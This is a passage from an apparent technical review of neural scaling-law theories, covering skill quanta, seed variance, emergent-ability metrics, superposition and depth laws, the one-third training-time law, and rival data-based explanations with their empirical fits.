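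Minniti and colleagues used this diagnosis to improve training. They wrote a short program for naming numbers, turned its subroutines into 20 quanta, and trained a network with that structure. They then trained an ordinary transformer to imitate the network's intermediate results as well as to give the right answers. The transformer's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 94.7%, and on numbers with internal zeros it rose from 61.7% to 89.0%. The gain came from quanta they had written by hand, for a task whose rules they already knew. They haven't applied the method to natural language, where nobody could write such a program. It is also an open question whether the same quanta would reappear in a second training run.

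### The role of chance

The sharp drops on some Pythia tokens could also be due to chance. Michaud and colleagues had only one training run for each model size, and a single run may do unusually well on a particular token. They suggested training many models of each size with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the data. If the loss on a token, averaged over seeds, falls smoothly as model size increases, the sharp drop in a single run may be noise. If the average still falls sharply, gradual progress on that token may be impossible.

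Mean accuracy can rise smoothly with network size even if learning is all-or-nothing in every run, so one has to look at the whole distribution of results across seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that failed on the longer numbers and one of networks that mostly succeeded. The share of successful runs increased gradually with network size, and so did the mean accuracy. A researcher with one run per size might see a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

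Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model. Training a large model 80 times would have been too expensive, so they made 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, and randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each. They then trained each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored almost zero because they didn't answer in the required format, and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. When the share was above 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter version relearned the format every time, even when the share was only 10%.

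In a third experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they followed neither consistently. The larger, six-layer networks behaved more discretely. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently followed the wrong rule.

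These results support the hypothesis that, for at least some skills, a network either has the skill or lacks it. They are evidence against the idea that all networks learn skills in the same strict order, since networks of the same size trained on the same data ended up with different skills. These differences need not affect the scaling law, because they can average out over many skills. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the distribution of the loss across seeds had one peak for the training text but more than one for the exam questions. However, Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that they expected some runs to learn and others not to, so the experiments do not show how common all-or-nothing skills are in ordinary text.

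### Are sudden abilities artefacts of the metric?

Sudden improvements on benchmarks were part of the original motivation for the quanta model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model has to produce an answer of L digits and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then correct with probability p^L. If p rises steadily, this score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly, while the number of wrong digits, L · (1 − p), declines steadily:

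| Probability that a digit is right | Five-digit answers fully correct | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

The GPT-3 models behaved as this argument predicts. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. On a larger test set, small models that had seemed unable to do the tasks scored slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled as emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct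 option first.

Other researchers reply that some jumps remain under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests this on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve only when a model's training loss fell below a threshold, even when performance was measured by the probability of the correct answer or the squared error of the predicted probabilities. In the experiments with many seeds, the networks also still formed two groups when measured by loss, and in some cases the groups were visible in the loss but not in the accuracy.

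A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps in BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues divide the total improvement on a task by the typical change from one model size to the next. If four successively larger models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 8.5, which is too low for the task to count as emergent, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, on which performance is discontinuous even after the metric is changed.

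Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the published jumps, but their argument has limited bearing on quanta. Michaud and colleagues found sharp drops in the loss itself, which is a continuous metric. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so a smooth curve could come from gradual progress on each question or from sudden progress on different questions at different model sizes. In the quanta model, performance on a task improves suddenly if the task depends on one quantum, or on several that are close together on the list, and gradually if its quanta are spread out. Both kinds of curve fit the theory, so benchmark scores are a poor test of it.

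### Are features the quanta?

Interpretability research offers another candidate for the basic units, the features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each of a network's hidden vectors as a sum of a few of them. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. Larger dictionaries find rarer concepts, much as larger networks are supposed to learn rarer quanta. The features may be the quanta, but this similarity doesn't establish it. If they are, the frequency exponent could be estimated from how often each feature is active.

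However, a feature is something a network represents, whereas a quantum is something it knows or can do. A quantum may need many features and share them with other quanta. A single feature in a small dictionary may also split into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. If a feature active on 1% of tokens splits into ten equally common ones, each is active on 0.1%. The list of frequencies therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the network.

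Line breaks show how hard it is to count units. They formed one of the 400 clusters in the smallest Pythia model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicts them. The model estimates how many characters the current line has and how wide the earlier lines were. It compares the two to estimate the remaining space, and breaks the line if the next word is too long to fit. In one example, the lines are up to 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The model continues the line with "tin" if that is the next word, but starts a new line for "aluminum".

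Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten that represent the number of characters in the line. Each was active over a range of counts, for instance 35 to 55 for one and 45 to 65 for the next, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. The average hidden vectors for each count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve that fitted almost entirely into six dimensions. The ten features marked positions along this curve, with two or three active at a time. To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers changed a vector's position within the six dimensions, and this changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break.

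Predicting line breaks could therefore count as one quantum, as the gradient clusters suggest, or as several, one for each step of the calculation. The dictionary has ten features for the first quantity alone, and a geometric description replaces these ten with one curve. Each way of counting quanta gives a different list of frequencies and perhaps a different frequency exponent. A model can also have the skill to a greater or lesser degree. When Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the count from the hidden vectors, the typical error was five characters. More precise counting would improve predictions near the end of a line, so the loss on line breaks could fall gradually even if the basic skill had appeared suddenly.

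### A weaker form of the hypothesis

Michaud now favours a weak form of the hypothesis. The evidence from language models is easiest to reconcile with a version that doesn't require every skill to appear suddenly or every network to learn skills in the same order. Under this version, a model's knowledge consists of many separable parts, predicting text requires some of them far more often than others, and larger models have a lower loss mainly because they have more of the rare parts. This would be enough to produce a power law, since Zou and colleagues derived the same exponent for patterns that a network learns gradually.

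Nobody has made the measurement that the weaker claim still depends on. The exponent comes from the frequencies of the parts, so testing the claim would require dividing a model's knowledge into parts whose frequencies are roughly the same whichever method is used. The parts would also have to include ones too rare for small models to have learned.

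## Measuring feature overlap, width and depth in real language models

The superposition theory depends on quantities that are easier to observe than skills. Every open model has a known width, and its output matrix contains one direction for each token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model scores each token by taking the inner product of its final hidden vector with that token's direction. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If two tokens' directions overlap, a hidden vector that points towards one also changes the score of the other.

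### Overlap and width in four model families

Liu and colleagues examined the output matrices of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature. Every token had a non-zero vector, and the vocabularies were far larger than the widths, so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent a close to 1. In the toy model, these conditions lead to a loss that falls as 1/m, where m is the width.

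The mean squared overlap between token directions was also roughly as expected. It fell approximately as 1/m, but the measurements were so noisy that Liu and colleagues didn't fit a line to them.

A matrix of random numbers, such as an untrained network's, would also pass both tests, because its rows all have non-zero length and random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The result is therefore weak evidence for the theory, and it doesn't show that training arranged the tokens in any useful way. Liu and colleagues compared overlaps with a random baseline only in their toy models. The measurement does rule out one way the theory could have failed. If the tokens had crowded into a few directions, their overlaps could have stayed large at any width.

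The loss is a more demanding test. Liu and colleagues measured it on four collections of text, using about 20 million tokens, and fitted

loss = c / m^b + constant

with the same c and b for all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text. The fitted exponent b was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on it, compared with 50% under an exact 1/m law. This result fits poorly with weak superposition of tokens, where frequencies with a close to 1 would make the loss fall very slowly.

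Liu and colleagues also inferred a width exponent for the Chinchilla models. The number of parameters in those models grew with width m as m^2.52, and the loss fell with parameters at an exponent of 0.35, which gives a width exponent of 2.52 × 0.35 = 0.88 ± 0.06. But this only restates the known parameter exponent in terms of width. Any theory that predicts a parameter exponent of 0.35 would fit it equally well, including the skills theory with a = 1.35.

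Both exponents also mix the effects of width and depth, because the wider models in these families are usually deeper too. Doubling the width of a Chinchilla model typically came with about 50% more layers, and the fit counts the benefit of those layers as an effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that designers choose depths close to the best trade-off, where the losses from limited width and limited depth should be similar in size and fall at similar rates. In 2025 they had no scaling law for depth to check this against.

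The output matrix is also only one part of the network, and the layers before it have to compute and represent abstract concepts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output matrix but do not identify what makes the whole network's loss fall. They suggest testing whether interference between features predicts how the loss changes when the width or feature statistics change.

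### Layers that average out their errors

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) studied depth separately. It considered three ways a network might use its layers. Each layer could build more abstract concepts from the previous layer's output. The layers could instead follow a smooth path in small steps, so that adding layers traces the path more accurately. Or many layers could each compute a noisy version of the same transformation, with errors that partly cancel.

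To find out which description fits, they measured how much each layer rotated the hidden vector on about 2 million tokens of web text. In a 24-layer Pythia model, the first and last layers rotated it by nearly 90 degrees, and the layers between them by roughly 26 degrees each. This pattern held for 99.6% of the tokens. The vectors for the other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle layers.

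The average turn in the middle layers shrank roughly in inverse proportion to depth, so deeper models made more but smaller changes. This does not fit the idea that each layer adds a new level of abstraction, which would lead one to expect a deeper model to keep the stages of a shallower one and add new ones. It would also lead one to expect easy tokens to need fewer layers than hard ones. Successive changes also pointed in largely unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth path each change would point in nearly the same direction as the last. Qwen2.5 and OPT models showed broadly similar patterns.

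This leaves averaging, which predicts a loss proportional to 1/l. Suppose that each of l layers contributes 1/l of the total transformation, with an independent error. The sum of the errors then shrinks as 1/√l, like the error in an average of l noisy measurements. Close to the best possible output, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/l. Quadrupling the number of layers halves the error and cuts this part of the loss to a quarter. For a smooth path, a similar argument gives 1/l³, so doubling the depth would cut this part of the loss to an eighth.

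Liu and colleagues tested both cases by training small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the larger network's layers all had different random weights, the loss fell roughly as 1/l, where l is the smaller network's depth. When its layers were all identical, which produces a smooth path, the exponent eventually rose to about 3. But it stayed near 1 early in training, and it also stayed there when the target predictions were sharply peaked, because learning was then very slow. Language models also learn peaked predictions, so a 1/l law in their loss would not be enough to show that their layers average. The better evidence is that successive changes point in unrelated directions.

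Liu and colleagues fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data with separate power laws for width, depth and training tokens. They left out the 40 points with the highest losses, most of them from early in training, and kept 203. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. When they treated the first and last layers as special and counted only the other l − 2, the depth exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2.

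This is better evidence for the 1/m law than the earlier fits, because the formula has a separate term for depth. It also predicted held-out points with an average error of 0.4%. The depth exponent is much less certain. Its standard error in the original fit was about 0.3, although it varied by only 0.02 when Liu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data and refitted the formula. If the larger figure is right, the data alone can't rule out an exponent of 0.7 or 1.7, but they are still strong evidence against 3.

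Even with averaging, different layers can do different jobs. Liu and colleagues gave a Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted its representation of the landmark, and then restored one hidden vector at a time to see which ones recovered the answer "Seattle". Two groups of layers mattered. The earlier group seemed to retrieve stored information about the Space Needle, and the later one seemed to extract the city. A model might have a fixed number of such groups, with extra layers making each group larger and its average more accurate. Liu and colleagues add that other mechanisms could produce the same depth law and similar hidden vectors.

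### The softmax and the one-third law

The third part of the loss comes from incomplete training. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes its slow decline to the softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum. A network can therefore make one token almost certain only by scoring it far above all the others. Training has to make the scores large, which it does more and more slowly.

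Suppose a network already ranks the tokens correctly, but the overall scale of its scores, β, is too small. Once β is large, the network is nearly certain of the right token on most inputs and has almost no loss there. Most of the remaining loss comes from inputs where the top two tokens are within about 1/β of each other, too close for the network to separate yet. The share of such inputs, and therefore the loss, is proportional to 1/β.

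Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/β² up to a constant. Therefore

rate of growth of β ∝ 1/β², so β³ ∝ t and loss ∝ t^(-1/3)

where t is the training time. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training.

The derivation requires that the correct predictions be sharply peaked, that β be large but still far below its target, and that some inputs have near-ties. Liu and colleagues give the example of "my favorite pet is a", which might continue with "dog" or "cat". If the correct predictions are flat, the loss falls exponentially instead. The time t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, rather than the number of steps, because a step with twice the learning rate moves the parameters about twice as far.

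The argument does not use the frequencies of skills or features. Liu and colleagues checked this with a single-layer network that ended in a softmax. The exponent stayed at 1/3 when they gave the inputs or the correct answers a power-law structure with any exponent between 0 and 2. They then removed the softmax and trained the same layer to minimise squared error. Without a power law in the inputs, the loss fell exponentially. With a power law of exponent a above 1, it fell as t^(-(a−1)/a), as in the quanta model. Whether the data affected the exponent therefore depended on the network's output and loss function.

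This might also explain why language models learn so much more slowly than the compressed student that Chen and colleagues trained, which had no softmax and whose loss fell with an exponent close to 1.

Liu and colleagues first estimated how peaked the correct predictions are for language models. The Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats is an upper limit on the average entropy of these predictions. If the scores followed a bell curve over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they would need a standard deviation of about 6.9 to give that entropy, which is above the roughly 4.6 at which the peaked regime begins. Real scores don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough check.

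They then evaluated four Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 13 points during training. Leaving out the first two points, they fitted each model's results with a power law in t plus a constant. The exponents were close to 1/3. After they subtracted the constants, the curves for all four sizes nearly coincided. A single power law fitted these curves better as a function of t (R² = 0.98) than as a function of the number of steps (R² = 0.93). Three OLMo-2 models gave similar exponents.

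These exponents are several times larger than the 0.037 to 0.06 that Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia training curves. Much of the difference probably comes from the constant, which removes the irreducible loss and any loss that depends on model size. It isn't known in advance, and a curve with few points often fits almost as well with a somewhat lower constant and a smaller exponent. But the agreement across sizes makes 1/3 more credible than any single fit would.

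The scale of the scores in the Pythia models at first grew roughly as t^(1/3), as the derivation predicts, but later stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in small networks with weight decay. They suggest that the parameters were then changing direction instead of growing, but they have no derivation for this case.

Attention heads also use a softmax to weight each earlier token. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) argues that any softmax trained to produce peaked outputs can add its own t^(-1/3) term to the loss late in training. If so, changing only the output of a language model might not remove the slow decline in loss.

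### One formula for training, width and depth

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the three laws in one formula:

L = c / t^(1/3) + c′ / m + c″ / l + L₀

The first term is the loss from incomplete training, the second is the loss from limited width, and the third is the loss from limited depth. L₀ is the irreducible loss. When a model sees each token only once, D can replace t.

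Liu and Gore's hypothesis is that the exponents stay the same for a wide range of data and architectures, which affect only the coefficients. This contrasts with theories in which the data determine the exponents. They fitted the formula to Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, a family of models that another group trained to study scaling. The main fits kept the exponents fixed, but they also let some of them vary as a check:

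| | Data used | Width exponent | Depth exponent | Time or data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | – | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Pythia | 8 models for time, 6 for width and depth | fixed at 1 | fixed at 1 | 0.31 to 0.37 (4 models) |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 points | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 points | inseparable from depth | inseparable from width | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

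The Pythia models support the time law much better than the width and depth laws. Liu and Gore left out the two smallest models when fitting width and depth, because the formula didn't yet describe them well. That left six values for fitting three numbers, the two coefficients and the floor.

In the Farseer models, depth always grows in exact proportion to width, so no fit can separate their effects. Liu and Gore could only measure how the loss falls with total parameters, and they fitted an exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01. They call this broadly consistent with 1/3, although the difference is about three times the stated uncertainty. They also left out the 80 points with the highest losses, a fifth of the data, because they judged that those models had too little training.

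Chinchilla is the only model family that tests all three exponents at once, and the results depend on which points researchers leave out. Liu and Gore dropped the ten points with the fewest training tokens and got 0.87 for width and 0.34 for data. In the depth study, dropping the 40 highest-loss points from the same reconstructed data gave 0.98 for width and 0.30 for data. Each choice brings one exponent closer to its predicted value and moves the other further away. Excluding early training is reasonable for a formula that describes only large, well-trained models, but it also makes the formula harder to refute. In both studies, the researchers chose how many points to drop partly based on the uncertainties of the resulting fits.

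The floor is uncertain too. For Chinchilla itself, a version of the formula with one term for total parameters gives a data term of 0.096 nats, a parameter term of 0.091 and a floor of 1.76. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives 0.163, 0.083 and 1.69. The totals nearly match, at 1.95 and 1.94 nats, but the reducible loss is about a quarter smaller in the newer fit. A good prediction of the total loss is therefore weak evidence of how much of it further scaling could remove.

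The formula also fits an older result poorly. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a narrower 48-layer one. With the coefficients from the Chinchilla fit, c′ = 381 and c″ = 2.98, the width and depth terms add up to 0.59 nats for the 6-layer model and 0.30 for the 48-layer model. At a total loss of two to three nats, 3% is less than 0.1 nats, well below the predicted gap of 0.29. The two groups used different data, and a 6-layer model may be too shallow for a formula about deep networks. Still, the 1/l term seems to overstate how much having very few layers increases the loss.

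### From the formula to parameters and compute

The width and depth laws together imply a law for the number of parameters. With N = 12 · l · m², a model of fixed size has a depth of l = N/(12m²), so the two terms become

c′ / m + 12 · c″ · m² / N

A wider model lowers the first term and raises the second, because it has fewer layers. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m³ = c′ · N / (24 · c″)

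The best width and the best depth therefore both grow as N^(1/3), so their ratio is a constant that depends on the coefficients. At these values, the depth term is half as large as the width term. Doubling both width and depth takes eight times as many parameters and halves both terms, so both fall as N^(-1/3), close to the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34.

Real models follow this rule only approximately. In the Chinchilla family, depth grew more slowly than width, roughly as m^0.67. The width term would then fall as N^(-0.37) and the depth term as N^(-0.25). Over a limited range, their sum could still look like a power law with an exponent near 1/3.

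For compute, write the reducible loss as A/D^(1/3) + B/N^(1/3). Training compute C is about 6 · N · D, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D, and therefore also the product of the two terms:

(A / D^(1/3)) · (B / N^(1/3)) = A · B · (6/C)^(1/3)

The sum of two positive numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are equal. Each term is then the square root of the product, and

reducible loss = 2 · √(A·B) · (6/C)^(1/6)

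The reducible loss is inversely proportional to the one-sixth power of compute, so halving it takes 2^6 = 64 times as much compute. To keep the model-size and data terms equal, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D must both grow as C^(1/2), as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. At the optimum, half of the reducible loss comes from incomplete training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

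Liu and Gore tested these predictions by grouping runs with similar compute and estimating the best model size in each group. The best size grew as C^0.51 for Chinchilla and C^0.52 for Farseer, and the lowest loss closely followed the one-sixth law in both. This is not a fully independent test, because they estimated the best sizes by fitting a curve with the exponents for parameters and data already set to 1/3.

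If the exponents are fixed, better data and architectures can help only by lowering the coefficients or the floor. Because the compute exponent is so small, lowering the coefficients for training, width and depth by 10% would reduce the loss by the same amount as using 1.9 times the compute.

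## Rival explanations and the tests that could separate them

In the skills theory, the exponents come from the data, while in Liu and Gore's formula they come from the network and the data mostly change the coefficients. Several other theories also trace the exponents to the data, but without a list of skills.

### Approximating a function on a data manifold

Suppose that the correct output varies smoothly with d properties of the input. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, imagine cutting the d-dimensional space of inputs into cubes of side s and fitting the function separately in each. The number of cubes is s^(-d), so a network with N parameters can afford cubes with a side of about N^(-1/d). If it fits a constant in each cube, the error is proportional to s. Networks built from ReLUs can fit sloping pieces instead, which reduces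 the error to about s² and the squared error to s⁴. Therefore

reducible loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(-4/d)

Cross-entropy gives the same exponent, because for small errors it also grows with the square of the error. The exponent is small when d is large, since halving the side of the cubes takes 2^d times as many parameters.

Here d is the dimension of the data manifold, not the number of raw inputs. Networks seem to map their inputs onto this manifold, a curved surface in the hidden space with far fewer dimensions than the space itself. Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the distances between neighbouring hidden vectors. When they trained networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, 4 divided by the fitted exponent closely matched this estimate. Simple image classifiers trained on small photographs also fitted the formula.

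GPT-2 did not fit the prediction that the scaling exponent is about 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. This mismatch doesn't refute the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, which can be higher when a function is simpler than its number of inputs suggests. The gap is wider when the irreducible loss is subtracted, since the Chinchilla parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a dimension of only about 12. Text may not have one well-defined dimension, since the measured dimension within a single passage was about 7.

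### Kernel spectra

Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples, as measured by a fixed function called the kernel. Very wide networks behave this way under some training conditions. The kernel splits the target function into patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how easily the method learns it. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) calculates learning curves from these eigenvalues. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) finds that the loss falls as N^(-α) with the number of parameters N, and as D^(-α) with the amount of data D, when the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(-(1+α)).

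The algebra is close to the sum over missing skills, with 1 + α in place of the frequency exponent a, but the data exponent differs. In the skills theory, an example teaches only the skill it uses, so learning rare skills takes enough data to include examples of them. In kernel regression, every example carries some information about every pattern, and D examples determine roughly D patterns, so parameters and data have the same exponent. Bahri and colleagues also showed that α is proportional to 1/d for smooth kernels on a d-dimensional manifold, which connects this theory to Sharma and Kaplan's.

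In image classifiers, Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent changed a lot when they switched datasets or added noise to the images, but not when they merged the classes into broader ones. This shows that the exponent depended on the input data. But they also found that when the training set is fixed and the network is already very large, the loss approaches its limit as 1/width for any data, because random variation between networks shrinks as they get wider. This is probably not the source of the width law in language models, which usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters, but it means superposition isn't the only possible cause of a width exponent of 1.

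Kernel theories have a more basic limitation: the kernel's features are fixed in advance, whereas language models learn theirs.

### Clusters near a critical point

None of this explains why skill frequencies should follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives a power law from percolation theory, the study of how random links join points into clusters. The points are possible inputs, arranged on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right output for both, and each cluster of linked points is a subtask. With few links, all the clusters are small, but as links are added, one giant cluster eventually forms. At the threshold where it forms, cluster sizes follow a power law.

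In six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(-5/2). Brill derives from this that the k-th largest cluster has size proportional to k^(-2), so a = 2, and the skills formulas give exponents of 1 for parameters and 0.5 for data. These predictions depend on weighting clusters by size when ranking them. Counting each cluster once would give k^(-2/3), which falls too slowly for the skills sum to converge.

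Each cluster is also a small 4-dimensional manifold. If the functions on the clusters are easy to fit, the loss depends on how many clusters the network has learned, as in the skills theory. If the functions are hard to fit, the network uses most of its capacity on the largest clusters, and the loss follows the manifold formula. ReLU networks, with 4/d = 1, are on the border between these two cases. Above the threshold, there is a giant cluster and only the manifold case applies. Brill suggests that real datasets are near the threshold because people choose tasks that are worth learning. On this account, nothing generalises when there are too few links, and the task depends on too many dimensions at once when there are too many.

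Brill's formulas fitted simulated clusters well. But the learner was a nearest-neighbour method that was given each point's cluster, so the test supports the algebra but provides little evidence about neural networks. Language models have data exponents well below 0.5, which Brill takes as a sign that more efficient learning is possible. That may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if disagreement with measurements is attributed to inefficient learning. The parameter exponent depends on what counts as capacity. If capacity grows with width instead of parameters, the predicted exponent for the Chinchilla models is 0.39, not far from the measured value. The loss is then proportional to 1/m, as in the superposition theory, but for a different reason.

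### Predicting the data exponent from the text itself

All these theories depend on quantities that are hard to measure in text, such as skill frequencies or the dimension of a manifold. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurable statistics to predict the scaling curve, and fits no parameters to that curve.

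One is the correlation between tokens. For every pair of tokens, they compared how often the two occur j positions apart with how often they would do so by chance. The strongest correlation in this table weakened with distance as j^(-q). In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about D^(-1/2), so a model can detect real ones only up to the distance where the two are equal:

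j^(-q) ≈ D^(-1/2), so j ∝ D^(1/(2q))

More data therefore lets a model make use of more distant context. The other statistic is how much this context helps. The conditional entropy, which is the lowest possible loss for a predictor that sees only the last j tokens, falls towards its limit as j^(-h). If the model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, the loss depends only on how far that reach extends:

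reducible loss ∝ j^(-h) ∝ D^(-h/(2q))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent h | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent q | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent h/(2q) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
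| Growth in usable context from ten times the data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Growth in data to halve the reducible loss | about 42 times | about 140 times |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes. The fitted exponents agreed with the predictions within their uncertainties, except when the fits on TinyStories included the largest samples, where the usable context was approaching the models' maximum. In a more detailed test, they plotted the loss against the amount of data separately for each context length. The curves started to fall at different amounts of data but nearly coincided when rescaled using only h and q. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss also approached its limit faster than the overall curve fell, as the assumption of fast learning requires.

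This is the most impressive quantitative prediction of a data exponent so far, though with reservations. Entropies can't be estimated directly from counts for long contexts, so the researchers estimated h from the losses of trained models. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests h is a property of the text. On WikiText, the correlations followed two different power laws, and the researchers used the one for distances up to about 32 tokens because the models' usable context fell in that range. Nobody has tested the formula on trillions of training tokens or on contexts of 100,000 tokens.

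The result supports the skills theory's general idea that the data determine the exponent, but the explanation relies on how far back the model uses context rather than on a list of skills. The two explanations could be compatible if using more distant context requires rarer skills. A data exponent of 0.185 would then correspond to a = 1.23. The result doesn't affect the superposition law for width, because the models were large enough that size didn't limit them. It does conflict with a universal data exponent of 1/3, since two datasets gave different exponents, both far lower.

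Cagnetta and colleagues think the data determine the exponent only within a broad class of deep networks. They expect shallow networks and kernel methods to learn too slowly within the usable context and to have worse exponents.

### Power laws without a power law in the data

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) used data with no power law. They placed about 53,000 links at random between 8,192 points, giving each point about 13 neighbours, and generated sequences by repeatedly moving from a point to a random neighbour. All points were about equally common, all steps from a point were equally likely, and correlations along the sequence decayed exponentially.

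The losses of two-layer transformers that learned to predict the next point still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The power laws fit better than the best exponential curves, with squared errors 24 times smaller for data and about 7 times smaller for parameters.

This is compatible with Hutter's result that the error on a finite list of equally common items falls exponentially, because Hutter's learner needs only one example to learn each item. A probability can only be estimated, and the estimate becomes more precise with more examples. If a learner counts how often each step occurs, its loss above the floor falls as 1/D. So ordinary sampling error is part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why the transformers' exponent was 0.75 instead of 1, and there is no similar derivation for scaling with parameters.

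Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards real language in stages. They used sequences in which each token depends only on the previous one, with probabilities taken from web text (a bigram model), then text generated by small transformers, and finally the web text itself. If the skills theory held for each dataset, one could calculate the data exponent from the parameter exponent b as b/(b + 1), which gives the last column:

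| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent expected from skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks, 8,192 points | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Random walks, about 1,000 points | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

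The skills formula is closest for the bigram model, whose token frequencies nearly follow Zipf's law, and furthest off for the random walks. For web text, its error is within the spread between model sizes. A power law in the loss therefore does not require a power law in skill frequencies, though the latter may still explain the exponents for language.

The superposition theory also doesn't require a power law in the data, so the random walks fit its general approach, but the specific exponents fit less well. Over the range of widths in these experiments, the parameter count of a two-layer model with a language-sized vocabulary grows roughly as m^1.3. The parameter exponents then correspond to width exponents of about 1.3 for the bigram model and 0.65 for web text, while the theory predicts 1 for both. The web-text models might be below their critical width, but then the theory would need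 a way to predict that width for real text.

Training choices also affected the exponents. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer models on the same web text with a more standard rule for setting initial weights and learning rates, the exponent for parameters fell from 0.50 to 0.35 and the exponent for data rose from 0.41 to 0.51. The context length and batch size also differed, so it is unclear which change was responsible, but the data alone can't have determined the exponents.

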